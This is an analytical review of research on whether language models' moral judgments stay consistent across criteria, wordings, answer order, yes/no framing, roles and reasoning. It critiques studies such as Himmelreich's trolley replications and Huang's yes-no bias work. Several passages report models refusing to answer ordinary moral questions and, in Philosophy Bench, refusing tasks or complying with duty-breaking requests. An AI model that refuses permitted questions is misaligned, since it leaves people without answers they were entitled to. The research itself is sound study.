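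The marks a model gives a theory on each criterion can change, as well as the weights it gives the criteria, and the mark for simplicity is the most likely to change. The philosopher Richard Swinburne treats simplicity as evidence of truth but, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which quotes him, leaves it unclear what "simplest" means. A model might give error theory a 9 because it has the fewest moral facts, or a 5 because it also has to explain how nearly everybody came to make the same enormous mistake. Either mark is defensible, but it isn't defensible to use the 9 when arguing for error theory and the 5 when arguing against it.

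### Holding the moral theory fixed

A model can give different answers under different standards without being inconsistent, so a natural check is to keep the standard fixed and see whether its answers agree. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tried this in *Incoherent by Design?* with deontology, utilitarianism (the consequentialist theory of maximising overall wellbeing) and virtue ethics. They wrote four scenarios. In the first, a woman with late-stage dementia asks every morning where her dead husband is, and her child lies to spare her the grief. In the second, a library manager divides money between busy branches and small ones. In the third, a hospital director chooses between palliative care for ten dying children and screening that would save 50 adults a year. In the fourth, a manager decides whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

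For each scenario and theory, they wrote three prompts that used the theory's kind of reasoning without naming it, and each prompt ended with "Is this morally correct?" They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Human annotators and software agents built on Google's Gemini then translated the 108 responses into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. If one response makes an act obligatory and another permits an alternative that rules it out, the formulas contradict each other. For each scenario, theory and model, the researchers compared the three responses in pairs and counted the pairs that conflicted.

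Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise a contradiction rate of up to 78%, which comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, the paper's results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The rates by theory are 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics. The paper gives slightly higher averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and about 14%, but these do not match its results for the individual scenarios. Llama accounted for 10 of the 19 conflicts, GPT-OSS for five and Mistral for four.

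Many of the prompts within each set aren't equivalent. If they were, even a rate of 18% would be serious. In one of the deontological prompts about dementia, the researchers described the lie as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth and asked whether that was correct. In another, they described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The two prompts contain arguments for opposite verdicts, based on different duties. A deontologist who believes in both duties has to weigh them, so it isn't surprising if a model's answer favors the duty emphasized in the prompt. The model may still be too easily swayed by the prompt's argument, since the situation is the same and a steady judge would remember both duties.

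The utilitarian prompts about libraries differ in their facts. In one, funding small branches gives internet access to people with no alternative and produces a large gain in welfare. In the other, dividing the money evenly overwhelms the busy branches and reduces library use across the city. Utilitarians should favour even funding more in the first case than in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the implied benefits vary between prompts and that this variation may explain some of the conflicts. If so, those conflicts are partly evidence that the models were following utilitarianism.

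The translation into logic also causes problems. In the paper's main example from the dementia scenario, Llama gave two similar replies. Both were sympathetic to the lie and ended by saying that the answer depends on further considerations. One mentioned motives and consequences, and the other mentioned weighing honesty against protection from harm, along with long-term effects. The translation turned "depends on" into "if and only if", which made moral correctness equivalent to a different set of considerations in each reply. The researchers counted a conflict because the two sets do not mean the same thing. But two conditions can differ in meaning without contradicting each other, and a person could easily hold both of Llama's views. The headline figure of 78% comes from this scenario.

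The prompts never named a theory, so it is also unclear whether the models adopted one. Llama's replies to the deontological prompts discussed compassion and consequences at length, which looks more like ordinary moral advice than deontology. A better test would explicitly instruct the model to judge by duties alone, keep the facts the same, and repeat every prompt many times. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how often two replies to the same prompt would have conflicted. The experiment shows that small models are easy to sway with one-sided descriptions of a dilemma, but not whether they can apply a moral theory consistently.

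### Telling a model to favour duties or consequences

Philosophy Bench, a test created by Benedict Brady, covers much larger models and states the standard explicitly. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, the test consists of 100 everyday scenarios in which a model must choose between keeping a norm and either getting a good result or doing what the user wants. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to get around the rules of a cancer study to enrol a child. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge by majority vote whether each response leans toward duties or consequences.

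With no special instructions, the models already differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a duty. Claude models stood out most on honesty, often refusing a task rather than deceiving anyone. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out many requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user seemed to want. Some of this behaviour may not really be consequentialist, because a model that does whatever the user asks, with little moral reflection, could look consequentialist on such a test without weighing any consequences.

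Brady then used the system prompt to push the models toward reasoning from duties or from consequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, but The Decoder gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how far behind the others were. Across all the model families, prompts favouring duties made models much more sceptical of arguments from consequences, while prompts favouring consequences had a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

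The size of the shift would matter less than whether Gemini returns to its usual answers when the instruction is removed, and whether it can distinguish the judgments it endorses from those it gave only because the operator set the standard. A large shift isn't by itself evidence of inconsistency, because the system prompt changed the criterion, and a model might shift only a little because it applies the new criterion badly rather than because it is committed to its usual view.

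The uneven effect has at least two plausible explanations. Post-training may already incline models to refuse, so a prompt about duties reinforces that training, while a prompt about consequences has to overcome it. Consequentialism may also support fewer of these requests than one might expect. Leaking customer data, for example, can ruin careers and destroy trust, so a careful consequentialist would often refuse too. Gemini, however, refused more often after any kind of moral instruction, including instructions to favour consequences. Perhaps any mention of ethics makes the model more cautious, in which case refusals are a poor measure of which theory it is using.

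The scores also depend on difficult judgments. *Where Paths Split* (2026), a paper on controlling moral reasoning in models, notes that it is hard to quantify how deontological or utilitarian a free-text answer is, even with human annotators. It instead measures the probability that a model will choose the word "deontological" or "utilitarian" as a label. This gives a precise number but relies on the model to classify itself. Philosophy Bench uses outside judges instead, but Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which served as judges, were also among the models tested.

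Researchers can also push a model toward a theory without instructions. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed list to them, known as a steering vector, changes what the model writes. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests vectors for Kantian deontology and for act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces. It uses three open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A separate model scores every response for both theories, giving up to two points each for the standard used, its application to the situation and its support for the conclusion. Scoring for both theories can show when a push toward Kant also makes a response more utilitarian. The main finding, given in the paper's title, is that the two kinds of vector are interchangeable.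 If that holds for instructions too, some of the apparent move toward duties may just be a move toward explicit moral theorising.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) comes closest to changing the criterion directly. It rewrites questions framed around consequences so that they are framed around rules, then compares the effect with that of steering. In a Qwen model, steering changed the gap between the model's scores for two answers by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the type of question, which changes the odds by a factor of roughly 2 to 18. Rewriting the question had a comparable effect, so the standard named in a question can strongly influence the answer, at least in this model. The unsteered model was only 18% accurate on consequence-framed questions of the permissive type. If "permissive" means that the expected answer allows the act, this is another case of a model being reluctant to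 let good results justify an act, as in Philosophy Bench.

### The comparison that is mostly missing

Few experiments change only the criterion. Those described above are about ethics, and most contrast duties with consequences, which are standards for judging acts. They don't show whether a model's answer changes when a researcher asks which moral theory is true, most plausible, most useful or best to live by. Researchers also need to make these comparisons in metaphysics. For example, platonists hold that numbers exist independently of people, while nominalists deny that such abstract objects exist. A model could reasonably call nominalism simpler and platonism more natural for a working mathematician, and a researcher would then want to know which it thinks is true, and why.

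A good test would cover perhaps 30 such disputes. For each one, the researcher would ask for the all-things-considered answer and then, in separate conversations, for the answer by each criterion. The researcher would word each criterion in several ways and run each wording many times. Suppose a model favours platonism in 70% of runs when asked which view is true and in 20% when asked which is simplest. That difference is acceptable if every way of asking for the simplest view gives about 20%. If "Which view is simplest?" gives 20% and "Which view makes the fewest assumptions?" gives 60%, the researcher has to check whether the model's answers reflect two defensible meanings of simplicity or just the change in wording.

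Some pairs of criteria should give nearly the same answer, so they are useful for checking consistency. A model that calls realism true but anti-realism more plausible seems inconsistent, because calling a view plausible roughly means that it is likely to be true. Truth and usefulness are less closely related. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) discusses Robert Nozick's suggestion that people first came to care about truth because true beliefs are useful for so many purposes. This is convincing for beliefs about bridges and medicines, where errors have consequences that people notice. It is much less convincing for beliefs about whether numbers exist, since engineers who disagree about that will build the same bridge. A model that treated usefulness as strong evidence about whether numbers exist would be making a mistake, unless it had a pragmatist theory of truth and applied it to other questions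 too.

The researcher should also ask the model for marks and weights, and use them to predict its overall answer. In the metaethics example, a model that gives practical guidance a fifth of the weight should favour naturalist realism. If it chooses constructivism in most runs, either it is using a criterion the researcher didn't ask about or it isn't using the weights it stated. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's review of the field, describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old, that makes the second possibility a real concern. The models' answers were about as consistent as people's, both within a questionnaire about abstract moral values and within a set of concrete cases. But their abstract values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of the cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. MINT Research calls the correlation essentially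 zero. That is too strong for the top of the range, where the correlation would be about 0.3, but these models' stated values were still a poor guide to their judgments.

The reasons a model gives may also depend on whether it writes them before or after answering. The same review describes experiments by Samway and colleagues with 640 versions of the trolley problem and more than 50 models. Reasoning written before the answer appealed more to duties, while explanations written afterwards appealed more to consequences. To find out which criterion a model used, a researcher should therefore collect both, then change a detail of the case that is relevant to only one of them. If a model's explanation is based on the number of lives saved, for example, making the two groups equal in size should remove the stated reason for preferring either.

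Before drawing conclusions from contested questions, the researcher would need to know that the model can apply each criterion at all. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), which proposes a measure of simplicity for choosing between scientific theories, argues that such a proposal should be tested on cases where the right choice is undisputed. Language models could be tested the same way. A model should be able to recognize that a theory with one unexplained force is simpler than an otherwise identical theory with two, however the question is worded. If it can't, its answers about the simplest theory of morality are very weak evidence of how it weighs simplicity.

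## Rewording the same moral dilemma

Many claims about models' moral views are based on a single wording of a dilemma, even though a settled view should stay the same when the dilemma is reworded. Repeating the experiment with other wordings is an easy way to find out how much of the result came from the prompt.

### The trolley problem in four wordings

In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o, which answers directly, with o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. They reported that o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers. It was more willing to sacrifice one person to save five in both the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. Their trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

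In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. With the original prompts and 1,000 runs per model and dilemma, he found the same broad pattern. He then ran four versions of each prompt 100 times per model. One was the original, one asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the scenario in full instead of naming it, and one asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of "Should I?" The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model answered yes to sacrificing one person.

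| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Scenario described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
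| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o rarely said yes to the original trolley prompt, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs. It said no in only 17%. When the prompt described the scenario or asked about permissibility, it said yes almost every time, as the reasoning models did. GPT-4o-mini, which also doesn't reason before answering, said yes in every run of the original prompt. Its answers call for some caution, because it also said yes to a trolley prompt in which Himmelreich had reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". The trolley results therefore give little support to the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

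The footbridge result holds up better. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini answered yes in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while the other two models never did. The original prompt mostly hid this difference because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time and o3 55%. Asking for "No or Yes" cut those refusals to 52% and 28%, and most of the extra answers were no.

Himmelreich calls the reworded prompts semantically equivalent, but only reversing "Yes or No" clearly preserves the meaning. That change never shifted the share of yes answers by more than 12 percentage points. Replacing "should" with "permissible" changes the question, because an act can be permissible without being something a person should do. Most people think it is permissible to give a stranger a kidney, but far fewer think they should give one. GPT-4o-mini could therefore consistently hold that pushing the man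 is allowed but not required, although its one-word answers can't confirm that it does. Describing the scenario also gives the model information it would otherwise have to recall.

Agreeing to pull the lever is weak evidence of utilitarianism. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about twice as many philosophers would divert the trolley as favoured consequentialism, so many of those who would divert it must have other reasons. Himmelreich concludes that all four models share a utilitarian default, but GPT-4o's answers favour diverting the trolley and oppose pushing the man, which is the typical non-utilitarian position. None of its 400 footbridge runs produced a yes, so its answer in favour of pushing in the January 2025 survey run looks like an outlier, though the survey used a different prompt.

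Himmelreich ran the original trolley prompt on the same version of GPT-4o on two days in March 2026, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% on 5 March to 14% on 14 March. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but he had not recorded the data that might have confirmed this. Researchers who test different wordings on different days could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording. The figures in the table avoid this problem because he collected them all on 14 March.

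### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Trolley problems are common in training data, so models may repeat familiar answers to them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests less familiar cases, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models had to assign blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed.

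Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's vocabulary. Some kept the first person and ended with "Am I at fault?", while others used the third person and called the narrator "the main person". Other edits added someone's opinion about who was to blame. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

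Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how the model was asked to answer. Normally the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In other versions it explained first, received the same instructions in the system prompt, or got the post with no instructions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first row is the percentage of posts for which three runs of the unedited prompt did not all produce the same verdict.

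| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edits | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |

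Surface edits probably have a small real effect on verdicts, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that these edits change verdicts no more than the models' own randomness does. They measured randomness by how often three runs of the same prompt failed to agree, but each edited post got only one new verdict, which counted as a flip if it differed from the majority of the original three. If a model's verdicts vary between two options, a new run of the same prompt will differ from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Randomness alone should therefore flip only about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts.

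Retelling the story from another point of view has a much larger effect, but the point of view may be relevant to the verdict. People who post in that forum are telling their own side, so a reader may reasonably allow for details they left out, while a third-person account sounds more neutral. The forum's question also differs from "Am I at fault?", because a person can behave obnoxiously without being to blame for the conflict. Some of the 24.3% may therefore be sensible responses to a slightly different question. GPT-4.1 also changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, which is harder to justify.

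Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the procedure matters more than any change to the story, but this is hard to judge because they tested the two on different samples. For the procedure tests, they chose posts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were evenly divided among blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts were the least likely to flip. The procedure tests therefore had a larger share of verdicts that flip easily. A fair comparison would use the same posts for both kinds of change.

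The 55% figure also includes a change of task. Without instructions, the models mostly gave supportive advice, and 21% of the responses contained no verdict. They blamed the narrator alone 9.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% under the normal procedure. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models' judgments changed, because a model can comfort a narrator it would still blame if asked for a verdict. Another model also sorted the advice into the five categories, which is difficult even for people. Two human annotators agreed on the category 66.1% of the time, though they agreed on whether the narrator was to blame at all 88.7% of the time.

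Flips were most common where the models were already undecided. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who tends to get anxious after caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey, and the narrator upsets her by asking if she is sure. Three of the four models blamed no one and the fourth blamed her. To measure how settled such verdicts were, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unedited posts 15 times each and computed

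NE = −(1/log 5) × Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of runs that gave verdict k, and the sum covers the five verdicts. This normalised entropy is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. Ten runs for one verdict and five for another give about 0.4. The estimated chance of a flip was roughly twice as high at 0.4 as at 0.05.

### Option order and labels

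A multiple-choice question adds its own cues to the dilemma. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) shows that these cues can badly mislead researchers. It re-examines a study by Takemoto that gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto's prompts called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". He used the models' choices to estimate how much they favoured the young over the old, humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and so on.

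When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", LLaMa2-7B-chat almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. A model that always picks the same label can seem to have preferences if some kinds of people appear more often under that label. In Takemoto's scenarios, choosing Case 1 counted as favouring the larger group about three times as often as choosing Case 2 did. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore seem to save the larger group 75% of the time, while one that always picked Case 2 would seem to prefer the smaller group.

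Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested more models. Larger models had clearer preferences, but these often differed from those Takemoto had reported. Two of the changes to the prompt help separate the effect of labels from the effect of position. One swapped the labels but not the descriptions, so that Case 2 came first. The other swapped the descriptions but not the labels. A model that always picks "Case 1" will change its choice of outcome both times, but a model that always picks the first option will change it only when the descriptions are swapped. Mistral-7B-Instruct changed 10% of its choices when the labels were swapped and 78% when the descriptions were swapped, so it was mainly following position. For LLaMa2-7B-chat, the figures were 65% and 52%, which suggests that the labels mattered too.

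The much larger LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct was steadier but still changed 37% of its choices when the labels moved. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a question changed 11% of its answers, compared with 69% of LLaMa2-7B-chat's. At the temperature of 0.6 that Oh and Demberg used, some answers would change even with identical wording, so their standard that a robust model would change none is too strict.

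### The pull of "yes" and "no"

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question may depend on its attitude to the act, the word "yes" or "no", and the order in which the answers are listed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects with about 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each of the 20 dilemmas offers a cost–benefit option, which harms somebody or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and an option that follows the rule.

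In the basic test, Huang asks the model whether it approves of the cost–benefit course and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. A model that favours the course should say yes to the first question and no to the second. Let p<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model endorses the course when answering "yes" means endorsing it, and p<sub>−</sub> the probability when answering "no" does. The bias is p<sub>+</sub> − p<sub>−</sub>, which is 0 for a model that endorses the course equally often under both wordings and −1 for a model that always says no.

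With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average bias of −0.91 across the dilemmas. Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and traced −0.21 of this bias to position and −0.70 to the words themselves. When the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", the model no longer tended to reject whatever the question proposed, so its bias was toward the word "no" rather than toward rejection. This weakens the defense that the model neither approved nor opposed, as a person with no strong view might.

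GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, its bias on yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, so an ordinary check would not have flagged it. With neutral labels in balanced order, however, it was strongly biased toward whichever answer affirmed the question (0.42 out of a maximum of 1). The effect recurred with other sets of labels. Perhaps a bias toward the word "no" cancelled the bias toward affirming in the yes-or-no format. Averaging over both answer orders removes position bias but can't reveal a tendency to affirm, because every version of the question includes an affirmative option.

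### How a small push reverses a close decision

Huang uses a simple model to explain why the same bias shows up in some dilemmas and not in others:

p<sub>+</sub> = σ((θ + m)/s) and p<sub>−</sub> = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The stance θ is how much more acceptable the model finds the cost–benefit course than the alternative. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning a tie. Huang estimates it from ratings on numerical scales, so it doesn't depend on the yes-or-no answers. The framing effect m is how far the form of the question pushes the model, in the same units as θ. The width s is how gradually the answers change as θ increases. A model with a small s switches abruptly from almost always rejecting the course to almost always endorsing it, while a model with a large s gives mixed answers over a wide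 range of θ.

Suppose a model leans slightly toward the cost–benefit course, with θ = 0.1, m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. When "yes" endorses the course, the probability of endorsing it is σ(0.4/0.2) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. When "no" endorses it, the probability is σ(−0.2/0.2) = σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The model therefore usually says yes to both questions, and the bias is 0.61. If the model strongly favours the course, with θ = 0.8 and the same m and s, the probabilities are σ(5.5) ≈ 0.996 and σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92, and the bias falls to 0.07. The push toward "yes" is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the decision less often when the model strongly favours one course.

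A low bias can mean that the form of the question has little effect on a model, or only that the researcher chose dilemmas on which the model has firm views. Huang found both. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still had an m close to zero, so the form of the question did have little effect on it. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, and its low overall bias concealed a push toward "no" and a push toward the first option. The calculation assumes that the form of the question pushes equally hard in both directions, which may not be exactly true. For some models, including Sonnet 4.5, Huang trusts the direction of the fitted push but not its size.

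### Indifference or habit

If order matters most in close cases, a model that always picks "A" may be expressing indifference in the only way the format allows. *Utility Engineering* (2025) defends this reading. It compares statistical models of preferences fitted with and without averaging a language model's choices over both orders, and treats the result as strong evidence that language models have learned to signal neutrality by always picking the same letter. On this view, averaging is right because it turns "always A" into an even split.

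*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) objects that a model would produce the same average if it simply followed the letter and ignored the options. A researcher who sees only averages may therefore mistake a habit for a considered neutral view. Including easy choices can help separate the two explanations, because an indifferent model should drop the habit when one option is clearly better, while a model that follows letters blindly should keep it. Oh and Demberg report high accuracy across prompt variations in cases with no real dilemma, which favours the idea that such habits mainly determine answers when the decision is hard. Even then, "indifference" may overstate what the model has worked out, since a model that can't tell how two considerations compare would behave the same way as one that has judged them equal.

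Researchers can also let models say that they are neutral. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, when asked to state their preferences, they chose "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in 48% to 100% of cases once those options were added. Forced choices had hidden these responses. *Are LLMs Ready for Hard Choices*, however, which introduces a dataset of contested public issues called HARDCHOICES, reports that models rarely claim neutrality and often give incoherent answers. The prompt format could account for much of this difference, since a model is probably more likely to choose neutrality when it is listed as an option.

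### Evidence that answers are steadier than they look

Moore, Deshpande and Yang offered an early defence of models' consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models, and measured how consistent the answers were across paraphrases of a question, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were relatively consistent on all four measures, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Models with only next-word training were more consistent than assistants. The assistants, like the 165 people in the study, were less consistent on some topics than on others. These models are now old, but the pattern agrees with the later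 results on close cases.

More recent data on answer order are mixed. In the screening questions for *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), each model answered each item 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. All 33 answers were the same for 82.7% of model-item combinations, and putting an option first raised its share by only 2.1 points. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asks models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Order barely affected GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed their choice in nearly half of the decisive pairs. Choosing between two desirable attributes may produce many near ties, so these figures don't show how often the same models would reverse a moral judgment. Still, current models clearly differ a lot in how much order affects them, and a new model isn't necessarily consistent. Huang likewise found that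 neither size nor release date predicted which models had the smallest biases.

Huang's other measurements showed more consistency. He had each model rate the two courses of action under 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction, and the resulting estimates of its stance typically differed by about 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1. He also let models state a decision in their own words and used other models to classify the responses. Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never classified the same decision in opposite ways. These decisions agreed closely with the ratings (the typical correlation was 0.87). A model can therefore have a fairly steady view of a dilemma and still contradict itself when it has to answer yes or no.

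This is compatible with the Reddit results, where removing the answer format changed more than half of the verdicts. Huang's prompts made clear that the models had to choose between two named courses of action, while the models in the Reddit experiment received only a personal story and could give any sort of reply. Open answers work well as a measurement only if the prompt makes clear what the model has to decide.

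Some variation is also compatible with a single ranking of values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a model's choices fit a ranking of seven moral principles if, for every pair, the model judges a violation of the higher principle to be worse with a probability of at least λ, where λ is 0.5 or more. If λ is 0.8 and the model ranks fairness above loyalty, it could judge the unfair act worse than the disloyal one in 85% of runs with one wording and 95% with another. Both results would fit the ranking, but a result of 30% with a third wording would not.

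### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering may make a model less influenced by the irrelevant word "no". In Huang's experiment, substantial reasoning reduced yes-or-no bias by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. Maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the influence of answer order on Sonnet 4.6, but not the influence of the words. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22 while its yes-or-no bias stayed near −0.08, so measuring only yes-or-no bias would have missed the improvement.

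A model may not reason even when reasoning is turned on. At a low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 did none on 99.1%. In a comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off", the model may therefore do almost no reasoning in either condition, so experimenters should report how much it actually reasoned.

The Reddit experiment is less encouraging. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, not much less than the 22% to 28% for ordinary models when the procedure changed. When models rechecked their conclusions under all three procedures, their verdicts agreed across the procedures only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. But different models tended to recheck on the same posts, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva think harder dilemmas caused both the rechecking and the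 disagreement.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* also finds that reasoning changes which cues affect a model but does not make it immune to them. The reasoning models gave steady answers to Himmelreich's trolley prompts, but on the footbridge prompts their answers varied with the wording far more than those of GPT-4o, which answered no in at least 97% of runs with every wording. Reasoning can make a model more responsive to a hard case, and its answers to that case may vary more than those of a model that simply follows a rule against pushing people.

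### Order effects in philosophers

Presentation also affects people's moral judgments, even those of professional philosophers who study such dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm intended as a means from harm merely foreseen. For example, a philosopher might read about pushing a man in front of a trolley before or after reading about diverting the trolley. Other scenarios concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck, the influence of chance outcomes on blame.

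The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups. It also influenced whether they later endorsed the general principles behind the cases. This second effect is perhaps more troubling, because one would expect philosophers to have views on principles like double effect before the experiment, rather than form them from the last two examples.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would protect philosophers from these effects. They used trolley cases and a well-known disease problem that describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers again did no better than other academics. The effects were no smaller when participants had to pause and think about other ways of describing the case, or among those who said they already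 had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue.

So we can't fairly conclude that a model has no moral views just because its answers depend on wording, unless we would say the same of many philosophers. But the comparison is limited, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of whole cases, while most experiments on models change the order of the answers within one question and start a new conversation each time. The nearest equivalent would be to have a model judge the footbridge case and then the lever case in the same chat. Framing effects are easier to compare, and models can do considerably worse than people on them. Huang cites work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models gave the same answer to opposite questions far more often than we would expect from human framing effects.

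People also have a better excuse for being inconsistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man has some reason to judge the lever more harshly, because the two cases are alike in many ways. Their only mistake is that their final view depends on which case they read first. A model has no such reason to say no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" but give compatible answers when the options are A and B.

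## Giving the model a different role or conversation

A model's answer depends on everything in its prompt, including text that doesn't change the question. For example, the system prompt may give the model a job, or a user may ask about free will at the end of a long chat. Sometimes this context is a good reason to answer differently, as when "You are a philosopher" might be a request to say what philosophers say. But a pleasant conversation about the stars is no reason for a model to change its answer about whether moral standards are objective.

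### Two questionnaires about the world

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* found that eight models gave the same verdict on 53 of 119 positions. It also tested how roles and conversations change those verdicts. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.3, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each answered two questionnaires ten times, with every question in a separate conversation.

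The first questionnaire, the Primals Inventory, has 18 statements about the world in general, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring." The model rates its agreement with each on a six-point scale, scored from 0 to 5. Three scores measure how safe, enticing and alive the model considers the world, where "alive" means that events have a purpose. A fourth, for how good it considers the world, combines its ratings of 15 of the statements. The researchers compared these scores with those of 5,171 adults, mostly Americans, who volunteered to take the test.

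The second questionnaire, which supplied the 119 positions, has 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, free will, knowledge, truth, morality, society and the universe. No human results exist for comparison. All the models described human nature as complex, people as equal and interdependent, political systems as unjust, and life as worth affirming. They differed most on whether morality has a source beyond humans, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether the group should come before the individual. Only DeepSeek and Qwen ever put the group first.

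The figure of 53 somewhat overstates the agreement. When every model always picks the same option from a pair, the study counts both the chosen and the rejected option as unanimous. Some options are also easy to reject, such as divination as a reliable source of knowledge.

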